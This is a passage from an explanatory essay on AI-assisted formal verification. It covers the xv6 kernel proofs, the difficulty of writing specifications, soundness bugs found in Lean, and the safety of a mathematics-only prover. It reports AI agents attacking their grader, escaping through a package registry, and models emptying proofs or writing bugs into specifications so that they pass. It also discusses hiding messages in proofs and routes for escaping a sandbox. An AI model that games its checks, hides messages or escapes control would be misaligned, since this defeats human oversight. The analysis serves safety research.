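The 102 days include building the framework for the proofs. If both researchers had worked on it every day, that would be about seven person-months, compared with twenty person-years for seL4's proof and tools. The comparison isn't exact, because seL4 is a product that companies use and its proof also covers leaks of information between programs, which the xv6 proof doesn't. But the xv6 proof covers multiple cores and describes the hardware in great detail. Even if these differences account for a factor of five, AI has cut the human time this kind of work takes several-fold.

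### What stays outside the proof

A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it correctly, but compilers make surprising changes. For example, xv6 divides a distance in memory by 360, and the compiler GCC replaced that division with a shift and a multiplication by a very large number. The same trick works on a toy machine that counts only to 15 and then starts again from 0. On that machine, multiplying any multiple of 3 by 11 gives the same result as dividing it by 3. For example, 9 × 11 = 99, and subtracting six 16s leaves 3. But 10 isn't a multiple of 3, and the same method gives 14, which is wrong. The xv6 proof therefore had to show that the distance is always a multiple of 360.

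Compilers also have bugs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies how these bugs affect zkVMs, systems that produce a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. If the compiler has changed the program's meaning, the proof certifies a run of the wrong program. The study used a set of known bugs in LLVM, which most Rust programs pass through on the way to machine code. An AI agent had up to four hours per bug to write a valid Rust program that would trigger it, and the study kept the cases confirmed by running the program. Verifying the compiled program, as the three large projects did, removes the danger from compiler bugs.

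Verified code still depends on the hardware it runs on. HACMS assumed that the processors worked and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. Proofs about machine code rely on a formal description of the processor, and the bug that Kaashoek and Zeldovich found shows that even an official description can be wrong. No description would include a flaw in one particular chip.

RISC-V is also relatively simple, and most computers don't use it. In October 2026 the security firm Zellic published a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs. The program begins by choosing a version of a text-comparison routine that suits the processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that the version it chose has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in a simpler library for RISC-V has 14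 instructions and 4 jumps. The theorem assumes one specific processor, and on another the program might choose a version that the proof doesn't cover.

Proofs usually don't cover timing either. A program that checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one always gives the correct answer, so it can be proved correct. But an attacker who measures how long each check takes can find the letters one at a time, which takes at most 208 guesses for eight lower-case letters instead of 209 billion. In a car, a correct command to brake is useless if it comes two seconds late. The xv6 theorem doesn't guarantee that anything will happen, for the same reason that the three checks don't prove that a loop ends. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran the system to check that it worked.

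Unproved code around a verified program can also cause failures. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the zlib compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports that Claude then tried to break the result overnight with over 105 million test runs. As quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the library's own code had no memory errors, and the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

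Finally, software updates can invalidate proofs. A proof about a compiled program applies only to that exact file, and altering one line of source code can move or change instructions throughout it. Few people would be willing to repair thousands of proofs after every update. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent could repair them within several hours each time, which may matter as much in practice as the lower cost of the first proof.

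### How much a proof-only system could do

As with the power-grid controller, verification is pure mathematics once people have supplied the specification and a formal semantics, which defines exactly what each instruction does in mathematical terms. The compiled xv6 kernel is a list of bytes, the processor is a set of definitions in Rocq, and the theorem is a formal statement about both. A strong enough proof-only system could therefore write all 1.6 million lines of proof, find the invariants and repair the proofs after each change. It could also write small programs that meet a formal specification.

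Narrower provers have had less encouraging results. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written in 2025, describes trying specialised models for Lean, none of which helped. They could prove single theorems, but a real project also involves choosing concepts, expressing them in Lean, splitting large theorems into small ones and working out why something has failed. Claude Code could help with all five tasks, though the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. A proof-only system could do more than prove single theorems, because splitting theorems and diagnosing failures are also formal work, but it would have more trouble choosing concepts.

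In the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the most capable models to plan large changes and keep the specifications meaningful, and found that weaker models were good enough for individual proofs. This suggests that a proof-only system could replace the weaker models. It would be a poor replacement for the most capable ones, because their work required understanding what each part of an operating system is for.

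Fixing bugs takes the same understanding. In one xv6 bug, debugging messages and ordinary output could collide on their way to the screen. A lock that makes one wait for the other would prevent this, but the original programmers let debugging messages skip the lock on purpose. Students who use xv6 often write code that gets stuck while holding the lock, and they need the messages to find out why. A proof-only system could detect the collision and prove that a lock prevents it, without being able to tell whether the lock is a good idea.

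Verifying software also weakens the main safety argument for a mathematics-only AI. To verify a kernel, the prover needs a detailed description of processors, memory, interrupts and disks, which its designers meant to withhold. Each failed proof may also point to a bug that an attacker could use. The description wouldn't reveal that the prover itself runs on such a machine, but a system trained on hundreds of kernels would know much more about computers than one trained on algebra.

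General coding models are the better choice today for writing proofs about existing code. They have done all the large projects, they can read documentation, and a kernel checks their proofs as strictly as it would check a proof-only system's. The case for a proof-only system is stronger when the AI also writes the code. A hostile general model choosing among the programs that meet a specification would know which hidden behaviour could be useful to it later. A proof-only system would know much less about what was worth hiding, if its training covered processors and programs but nothing about the people and networks around them.

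## Writing the specification

A specification for a sorting program should require that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If it required only order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. If it ignored repeats, a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The full specification allows exactly one correct output for any list of numbers, and checking that output takes no knowledge of the world.

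Most real lists contain more than numbers, though. A hospital, for example, might sort waiting patients by urgency. If two are equally urgent, the specification allows either order, but the hospital probably wants to see whoever arrived first. That requirement comes from how people think about queues, and nobody could derive it from a theory of lists.

Experts can also miss that an empty list satisfies a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. The specification required every item in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automatic test showed that an empty result always satisfies it. The corrected version requires an item to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

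Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a user informally wants into checkable specifications. He considers checking those specifications the main bottleneck, because the user is the only authority on what the user meant.

### A pump that must not overdose anyone

Many hospitals use pumps that let patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. After each dose, the pump ignores the button for a while, which is called the lockout interval. Suppose the manufacturer wants a proof that the pump never gives a harmful dose. Morphine builds up in the body, so whether a dose is harmful depends on the earlier ones. A very simple formal version is

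```
model:         A′ ≤ f × A + m
requirement:   A ≤ H at all times
```

A is the amount of morphine in the body, in milligrams, just after a dose, and A′ is the amount just after the next dose. m is the size of each dose, H is the largest safe amount, and f is the fraction that remains after one lockout interval. If A is at most m/(1 − f), then A′ is at most f × m/(1 − f) + m, which equals m/(1 − f). So a patient who starts with no morphine is safe whenever m/(1 − f) ≤ H. With m = 1 and f = 0.9, the amount never exceeds 10 mg.

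A proof-only system could find this proof in moments. It couldn't work out any of the numbers, or notice what the model leaves out:

| What the formal version needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The dose per press, m | The pump's settings and the strength of the solution that staff loaded |
| The fraction that remains, f | Measurements of the drug in earlier patients |
| The largest safe amount, H | Clinical studies and a doctor's judgement of this patient |
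| Other drugs with similar effects | The patient's records, if they are complete |
| Errors in oxygen and pulse readings | Tests of the sensors on moving, living people |
| What staff and visitors do | Incident reports and time spent on wards |

A dose of 1 mg is realistic, since *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* describes a pump that delivers this much per press. The 0.9 is invented, and no single value would suit every patient. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* explains that anaesthetic drugs accumulate in tissue, and that pumps that target a chosen concentration adjust for weight, height, age and sex. For a patient whose f is 0.95, the limit doubles to 20 mg.

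Staff can also raise the limit. *Safety and monitoring of patient-controlled intravenous analgesia*, a study of German hospitals, reports that accounts of serious incidents point to wrongly programmed pumps, other sedating drugs, and an extra continuous infusion of an opioid. An infusion that adds 0.5 mg per interval raises the limit in the example from 10 mg to 15 mg. If a nurse loads a solution five times too strong, each press delivers 5 mg and the limit becomes 50 mg. The proof would still be valid, but the specification would not describe the pump at the bedside.

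Some of the missing facts are decisions that have yet to be made. The pump in the first of these studies pauses when oxygen or pulse readings cross a safety threshold, but sensors sometimes lose the signal. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* warns that a simple automatic controller may become erratic when this happens. Someone has to choose what the pump does without a reading. Stopping may leave a patient in pain because a clip fell off a finger, while continuing may mean missing the start of an overdose.

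Like the empty list, a pump that never delivers anything meets the requirement, because it can't give a harmful dose. The specification therefore has to require some pain relief as well. A longer lockout makes overdose less likely but relief less effective, and deciding how much risk to accept for better relief is a moral question as well as a medical one.

### Faults that a prover can find

A proof-only system could find many faults in a specification without information about what the specification is for. Suppose the lockout in the example is ten minutes, and doctors add the requirement that the pump always respond within one minute. A patient who pressed every minute would then approach 95 mg. If H is 10, a prover could show that no pump meets both requirements for such a patient, and give the sequence of presses that proves it, but it couldn't determine which requirement the doctors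 should relax.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define several of these faults exactly for programs in Dafny. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that a specification accepts for the input x. Then the specification is

```
strong       if A(x) has exactly one member for every valid x
weak         if A(x) has more than one member for some valid x
infeasible   if A(x) is empty for some valid x
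vacuous      if no x is valid
```

A strong specification also needs at least one valid input. To prove that a specification is weak, their tool looks for a second program that meets it but gives a different output from the original on some input. For example, one program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 passes the same verification.

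The tool proves that a specification is strong by showing that any two outputs that meet it for the same input must be equal. Silva and colleagues produced certificates that specifications were strong or weak for 3,910 small programs, 91 percent of them fully automatically. They found that 85 percent of the specifications were weak. In a hand-labelled set, 20 of 218 labels were wrong, and 19 of those 20 were on weak specifications that people had labelled strong.

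A strong specification can still be wrong. "Return the list in descending order" is strong, but useless to someone who wants ascending order. A weak specification may be right, since a person who asks for a shortest route usually doesn't care which of two equally short routes they get. A weak specification is dangerous only if it accepts an output that would be a problem for someone. Silva and colleagues recall that IronFleet, a verified distributed system, had a specification that didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification. In a payment system, that change could charge customers twice.

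Similar checks work on mathematical statements. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers on about 10,000 statements in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. For 398 problems, the checkers produced machine-checkable evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or assumptions that nothing can satisfy. They also raised thousands of warnings, often about Lean's conventions. In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 = 0, so a formula can look faithful to the one on paper but mean something different.

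These checks can't detect an assumption that is possible but false. The early xv6 theorem, for example, assumed that every restart begins with a fresh disk. A search for impossible assumptions would have passed this one because it isn't contradictory. The mistake is obvious only to someone who knows that people expect their files to survive a restart.

### Turning a difference into a question

A prover can also compare two specifications and find a case where they differ. In Lahiri's example, a request to remove duplicates from a list could mean keeping one copy of each item or dropping every item that appears more than once. Given formal versions of both, a prover could return the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, for which the first requires 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second requires 1, 3, 4. Both specifications are consistent and strong, and no proof can establish which one the user wanted, so the remaining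 step is to ask the user one question.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, works this way. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly evaluated from 40 to 84 percent.

If each answer eliminates half the candidate versions, ten questions are enough to choose among a thousand. This only works if the right version is among them and the user knows the answers. For the pump, two versions might differ only when the oxygen reading is missing. A proof-only system could find this case, but it would express it as values of variables, and somebody would have to explain to a doctor that those values mean the clip has come off the patient's finger.

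### Mathematical statements that miss their source

Specifying a problem in pure mathematics takes fewer facts about the world than specifying a physical device such as a pump, yet formal statements often differ from the originals they translate. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40 percent of the formal statements in a benchmark that researchers had used for years. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of mostly open problems, had 3,604 statements and 511 accepted corrections in October 2026.

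That count comes from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They took much more care with their own collection, spending ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand and having mathematicians with Lean experience review every statement. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the files, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. Nobody has found another since the release.

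The audit also found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the published theorem is false. One theorem's bound contains the logarithm of a size, and fails when that size is 1 because the logarithm is then 0. Such gaps don't mislead specialists, who know what the authors meant. But a literal translation would be false, so the translator has to understand what the text was meant to say. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) has a category for sources that are mistaken or clearly not as intended, and cites Erdős problem 728, the divisibility problem that two amateurs solved with a chatbot.

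AI translators have improved quickly. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested them on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 wrote valid Lean for 87 percent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 58 percent as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. One source statement was that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version was false because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity.

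Feedback from Lean raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the judges rejected the translations that made up 22 of those points. A model can often remove an error message by dropping the condition that caused it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes similar failures in another system. The first five files that system produced compiled because they were empty. After the developers required some content, the system defined a "congruent number" as simply `True`. After they discouraged that, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem.

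GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83 percent of each model's translations. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations more closely and attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, the textbooks may have been in the training data, and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Even so, the best current models probably make few mistakes when a textbook already states the claim clearly.

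Many questions, including most of Levine's open problems, don't state a claim. "Find the largest n with this property" becomes a theorem only after someone supplies the number or finds another way to encode the question. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani et al., 2026) reports that a simple one-step translator put a guessed answer into the statement in 71 percent of cases. A design that drafts in stages and checks the meaning as well as the syntax reduced this to under 3 percent.

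### Specifications written by AI for programs

Programs are harder to specify than textbook theorems because the English description is often incomplete. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 581 problems from a programming contest site and asked for formal specifications. It checked the specifications against right and wrong answers, using tests that included inputs contestants had written to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro specified 78 percent of the problems correctly, two other leading models got 51 and 58 percent, and open models got at most 26 percent. Stronger models have come out since.

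A model that can write a correct program for a problem may still write a wrong specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems, each with a single right answer per input, for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model wrote a correct program for 153 of them. Unlike a program, a specification has to state every condition that makes an answer correct, and it can be too loose or too strict. For a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, one faulty specification accepts any position where the number occurs, and another rejects every list with repeats.

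*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower best score of 28 percent on 164 small problems. Its test requires a model to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts every correct example. The best model could prove this for only 30 percent of the specifications that human experts had written, so the low score mostly reflects the difficulty of the proofs.

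The most worrying results concern existing code that may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models an English description and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. For 903 faulty programs, each model wrote a specification that could be shown to match the description only about a quarter of the time. This count is conservative because the automatic check couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning.

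In 33 cases, a faulty program passed verification against GPT-5.5's specification. In six, the specification was too vague to exclude the bug, and in the other 27 the model had written the bug into the specification. Specifications that follow the code are also easier to prove. When the program was correct, the models' specifications passed more often if the models saw only the code than if they also read the description. A developer who rewards a model for successful proofs may therefore teach it to describe what a program does instead of what it should do.

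Ordinary tests are a good defence against faulty specifications for small programs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that test examples exposed every faulty specification in a set of 110 Dafny programs, though a few faults required examples that were supposed to fail. But somebody has to know the right answer to each test. Anyone can supply it for a sorting program, but a tester of the pump would need to know how much a given patient should get, which is what the specification was supposed to settle.

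### How far people can review

A general model could write the specification for people to review, but in a large project they would have a lot to review and could miss mistakes. In the Signal project, people had to review only about 1 percent of the code. For ten million lines of code, 1 percent is 100,000 lines, and every definition in them has to be right. If each definition has a 2 percent chance of containing a mistake after review, a specification that depends on 20 definitions has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, and one that depends on 100 definitions has an 87 percent chance.

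AI can help with the review, as the audit of the Annals statements found. But better translators also make the alarms less informative, as Zhang and colleagues show with a simple formula. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that a checker misses, and r the share of right ones that it rejects. Then

```
share of alarms that are real = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)r)
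```

If m and r are both 10 percent and 30 percent of translations are wrong, 79 percent of alarms are real. If only 1 percent of translations are wrong, 8 percent of alarms are real, so reviewers would investigate about a dozen alarms to find one mistake. They may well stop looking closely.

An AI reviewer's approval is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Across the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but the researchers do not count this as independent confirmation because different models tend to make the same mistakes. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that tests by Agarwal and colleagues had shown to be wrong. For this reason, *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalising whole textbooks, uses AI reviewers only to sort cases and leaves the decision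 to a human expert.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. In the *Beyond Compilation* study, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70 to 75 percent of the time on the translations that needed the closest reading. Three reviewers gave the faulty version of the statement about matrices scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

ARIA's programme treats this as a research problem. Ammann writes in its 2026 thesis that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. One part of the programme covers elicitation, which means helping people express what they want when their knowledge is tacit or divided among several people. For the pump, that could mean interviewing the nurse who knows how staff silence alarms as well as the pharmacologist who knows the dose limits. Another part develops auditing tools that show reviewers edge cases,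 counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Monitors would also compare the mathematical model with what happens in use.

The programme also addresses whose wishes a specification should reflect. Patients, doctors and insurers may accept different risks, so it looks to economics and social choice for ways to combine their preferences. These are aims, and the programme runs only until the end of 2027. Better tools could help reviewers work much faster, but combining preferences requires agreement on what is fair, which better tools would not provide.

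### Where the general model's risks come back

If a general model writes the specification, it can do harm without writing a false proof. Suppose it lists the sedatives that make morphine more dangerous and leaves one out. A proof-only system would prove the morphine pump safe, and the kernel would accept the proof. Asking the prover for counterexamples wouldn't help, because a drug with no symbol in the formal model can't appear in one. Only somebody who knows the omitted drug could notice it was missing.

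A model that conducts the elicitation can also get a flawed specification accepted by asking people only about cases where every version of the specification gives a harmless answer. None of this requires a hostile model. GPT-5.5 wrote bugs into its specifications with no apparent motive.

In a sensible division of labour, people would first write their requirements and test cases, before seeing any program. General models from two companies would then draft formal versions separately, and a proof-only system would try to prove the drafts equivalent or find a case where they differ. People would settle each difference. In *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed a simpler version of this process for a theory of data compression, checking the formal definitions against the intended mathematics themselves and then using AI to complete the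 proofs.

A mathematics-only prover is well suited to comparing the drafts because it knows nothing about pumps or patients, and so has no basis for deciding which differences to hide. If it reports a difference, people can check the case, and if it claims that the drafts are equivalent, the kernel can check the proof. If it produces neither a difference nor a proof, people should not assume that the drafts agree. Even equivalent drafts can omit the same drug, especially if the models that wrote them were trained on the same textbooks about morphine.

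People have to trust the general model more when they have written down less of what they want. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which turned published internet standards into verified code for reading 20 network formats. Committees had already debated those formats, so the AI had a detailed text to follow and engineers could compare its work with that text. A hospital has dosing guidelines and incident reports, but no document that lists everything that can go wrong at a bedside. Corrigibility has no agreed definition, so a general model asked to formalise it would have to decide much of what the word means.

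## Whether the proofs and the prover can be trusted

Even if everyone agrees on a specification, a proof that a system meets it rests on assumptions that the proof can't check. Kang and Kim name four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees anything about a real system:

1. The checker is sound, so it accepts only valid proofs.
2. The logic is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
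3. The definitions mean what people intended.
4. The mathematical model matches the system that people deploy.

### Why a proof can't establish its own conditions

When an unsound checker accepts a false theorem, it prints the same "accepted" as it does for a true one. Soundness has to hold for every file anyone could submit, so a long record of correct verdicts doesn't establish it, just as passing tests doesn't establish that a program is safe.

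If a logic is consistent, its proofs that something bad never happens can be trusted. Suppose a logic proves that a program never deletes a file, but on some input the program deletes one at step 1,000. Running the program on that input for 1,000 steps is a finite computation, and any logic strong enough for this work can prove its result. The logic would then prove both that the program never deletes a file and that it does, so it would be inconsistent.

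Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and this applies to Lean's logic. A stronger logic can prove that Lean's is consistent, but then people have to trust the stronger one. Kang and Kim still think proofs are worthwhile, because people then rely on a single claim about the logic instead of a new unproved claim for every program. All the proofs share that claim, and logicians have studied it for a century.

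A proof that something good eventually happens can be wrong even if the logic it uses is consistent. Since Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, someone could add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without causing a contradiction. The new logic proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually succeed, although the search runs forever. In the same way, a consistent but badly chosen logic could prove that a pump will eventually deliver a dose when it never does.

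Logicians can at least compare Lean's logic with better-known ones. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) cites an earlier proof that an older version of Lean is consistent if standard set theory, with extra axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Lean 4 changed the logic, so that proof no longer applies directly. Carneiro also found an error in the older work and had to downgrade some of its theorems to conjectures, including one that every expression in Lean has essentially one type. The consistency result for the older version still holds because it can be proved another way.

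A proof only establishes what follows from its definitions, not that they are the right ones. In October, OpenAI's collection of manuscripts included a Lean proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Kang and Kim point out that someone still has to read the definitions to see whether they match what number theorists mean, and that the catalogue listed its formal statements as unchecked.

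Mathematicians can treat the checker, the logic and the standard definitions as shared background, but the match between model and reality differs from system to system, and attackers look for mistakes in it. Before the July escape, for example, OpenAI's tests had not revealed that agents could make the package registry send other kinds of requests.

### How AI found errors in Lean

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness error in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. In 2026, people using AI found several in Lean 4. Each could make Lean accept a proof of "false", from which every other statement follows.

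The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe the two errors that Lean's developers fixed in July, and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more:

| Fixed in | Who found the error | What still protected users |
|---|---|---|
| July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The recommended procedure for untrusted proofs |
| July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The latest version of nanoda, an independent checker |
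| September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda |
| September | Selsam, with the same models | Probably lean4lean, another checker, but not nanoda |
| September | Selsam, with the same models | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime |

Kumar's discovery is the most worrying of these. On 25 July he published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it, each because of a different error. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a recent report of nanoda's error. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving a small example of the problem.

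The display around a kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's usual marks of success beside a nonsensical proof. The firm found the flaw that made this possible while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review, and stresses that the flaw was not in the kernel.

These errors cast little doubt on ordinary mathematics, because a mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident. The three errors from September all required deliberately constructed input. Such errors matter much more when the proofs come from a superhuman system that nobody trusts.

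Such a system wouldn't need hostile intentions to exploit flaws in the proof checker. If training rewards every proof that the checker accepts, a network that happens to find a way to prove "false" can earn the reward for every problem. In July, according to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's agents attacked the program that graded them before they attacked anything else. Developers could watch for this by asking the prover to prove some statements and their negations, since the checker should never accept both. A hostile prover could avoid detection by using the flaw only on a theorem that mattered, but a system trained only on mathematics would have little idea which theorems matter to people.

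### More checkers, and proofs about checkers

Carneiro lists three defences against soundness errors: testing, writing independent checkers and proving a checker correct. Tests often miss soundness errors because the errors tend to occur in situations the developers never considered.

Writing another checker is now fairly easy. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares them, listed 36 checkers in late November 2026, including some written in COBOL and assembly language. It ran them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The official kernel accepted none of the invalid ones, but nine other checkers accepted at least one. Extra checks take little computing time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, while the fastest checker takes about one.

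*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends checking proofs from untrusted sources with a tool that can require several checkers to agree. The reference listed two checkers that the tool supported for Lean 4.31, and Lean now ships with five. A false proof has to pass all of them, which is much harder than passing one, but the Collatz file shows that a single proof can combine several errors. Checkers can also share an error. Carneiro based part of lean4lean on the official kernel, and lean4lean had the error that Kumar found.

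Two of the five checkers come with proofs that they are correct. A small kernel makes such proofs easier because there is less code to reason about. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule them out, because they show only that the program follows the rules of the logic, not that the rules are consistent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports proofs of correctness for parts of lean4lean's kernel. The work exposed one soundness error, which has since been fixed.

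Some program still has to check the proof that a checker is correct. If that program is the official kernel, an error in the kernel could hide an error in the new checker. This is unlikely by chance, though, and people can recheck the proof with other programs. Verified checkers also rely on compilers and hardware. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean now requires a recent version of an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers, because errors in older versions could occasionally lead to unsound results.

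The evidence from 2026 favours using several checkers and updating all of them often. If a reactor or a hospital depends on a theorem, it would also make sense to keep the proof and recheck it whenever somebody finds a new error.

### What each wider output adds

A sound checker protects people from false theorems, but a hostile prover might do harm in other ways. The amount of harm depends largely on how much of the prover's output people use.

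If the output is one bit, people learn only whether the checker accepted a proof of the theorem they chose. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't need to read the proofs about xv6, so for a finished program with a good specification, one bit provides most of the benefit. Yudkowsky calls this design useless in his dialogue, and he is close to right about theorists, because they want to know why a conjecture fails.

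The main fears about this design are that the prover gets the checker to accept an invalid proof or escapes through the computer it runs on. Supporters reply that people can use several checkers and set in advance when the answer will arrive. The prover can still withhold proofs. If it proved one reactor controller safe but not a better one, engineers might choose the worse controller. To cause this on purpose, the prover would need some idea of what the controllers were for.

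People who keep a whole proof without reading it can still recheck it later, repair it after a software update or attach it to a program as proof-carrying code. But opening the file can be dangerous, because Lean files can contain programs that run during checking. The Lean Language Reference warns that building a malicious library without protection can compromise the user's machine. The tool it recommends therefore builds the file in a sandbox, extracts the bare proof, which has no commands to run, and checks that proof outside the sandbox. A proof-only system could avoid much of this risk by writing only bare proofs.

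A bare proof can still hold a hidden message. If 1,000 of its steps could each be done in two equally good ways, the choices can encode 1,000 bits. People would never notice the message, but a later AI trained on the library might. Another program could reduce the room for such messages by rewriting every proof in a standard form.

Theorists gain much more when they read the proofs, because a counterexample can show them how to repair a definition. But a brilliant and hostile prover could use its proofs to influence them, or teach them techniques that lead to more dangerous AI. The usual reply is that the prover has no information that anyone reads its proofs, so it can't adapt them to readers' weaknesses. This is a good reply to fears of deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't address the risk that useful mathematics happens to be dangerous.

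The widest range of output includes theorems and designs that the prover chooses itself. This could help most with the shortage of definitions, but it also carries the greatest risk, which is that people build a design with a hidden flaw. They can require a proof that the design has certain properties. This works well for a small program with a complete specification but badly for a new kind of AI agent, because nobody can yet specify everything that would make one safe.

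The prover's lack of knowledge about the real world gives little protection if it designs a new agent, because people would train that agent on real-world data. A flaw in the design could also be accidental. Researchers should be as cautious with an agent designed by a proof-only system as with one designed by a general model.

### Whether ignorance limits a very capable system

Supporters of mathematics-only AI argue that no mind, however intelligent, could deduce the physical world from the Peano axioms. Some concede that a sufficiently powerful mind might still escape, but say people don't need to build one, because a prover slightly better than the best mathematicians would be enough.

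Sceptics answer that a prover doesn't need to understand people to escape. In their scenario, it breaks out of its software, takes over the computers it runs on, and infects a developer's machine when the developer logs in to debug the prover. They say developers will log in because nobody spends millions on a training run without examining the result.

Supporters can reply that this plan requires detailed knowledge of computers, which pure mathematics doesn't contain either. This reply is weaker if the prover also trains on programs, because removing variable names eliminates clues about people but not about machines.

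A prover learns from feedback as well as by deduction, though both sides talk mainly about what a system could deduce. The feedback includes facts about the machine that don't follow from any axiom, such as which proofs run out of time and which files crash the checker. One of the errors that OpenAI found in Lean can be exploited only on computers with plenty of free memory. Training could teach a network to exploit such an error even if the network had seen no text about computers and had no concept of a computer.

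Tricking a checker is much easier to learn than infecting a developer's laptop, because ordinary training rewards the trick immediately, while the infection takes a long series of steps that go unrewarded along the way. The system's ignorance of the world outside mathematics therefore seems to protect well against schemes that involve people, but poorly against exploits of the checker. This judgement is untested because nobody has built a superhuman proof-only system, and it becomes less reliable as the system becomes more capable.

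Developers could keep the prover ignorant of its surroundings for longer by stopping training before putting it to work and clearing its memory after each problem, so that what it learns can't accumulate. They would still need a secure sandbox. Kang and Kim note that a sandbox works only if it covers every way out, which tests can't establish. Verified software such as seL4 could help, though a superhuman prover might find a flaw that DARPA's hackers missed, especially in the hardware.

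### Attacks that need only mathematics

A prover could also cause harm while contained, if the people who run it ask it to prove dangerous theorems. For example, they might ask it to break a scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. One such scheme is HAWK, which its designers submitted as a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers.

Suppose the prover found an attack that halved the key strength of a scheme like this, say from 128 bits to 64. Breaking a key would then take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, or 18 billion billion times fewer. If researchers found the attack before anyone used the scheme, its designers could withdraw it, but a criminal who found the attack once the scheme was in use might be able to forge users' signatures.

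A strong enough proof-only system could probably find such attacks, because a signature scheme is a set of mathematical definitions. Somebody could write the definitions in Lean and ask for a procedure that provably recovers a private key in fewer than 2⁶⁴ steps. They could also attack a single user by asking for a proof that some private key matches that user's public key, since an obvious proof is the private key itself.

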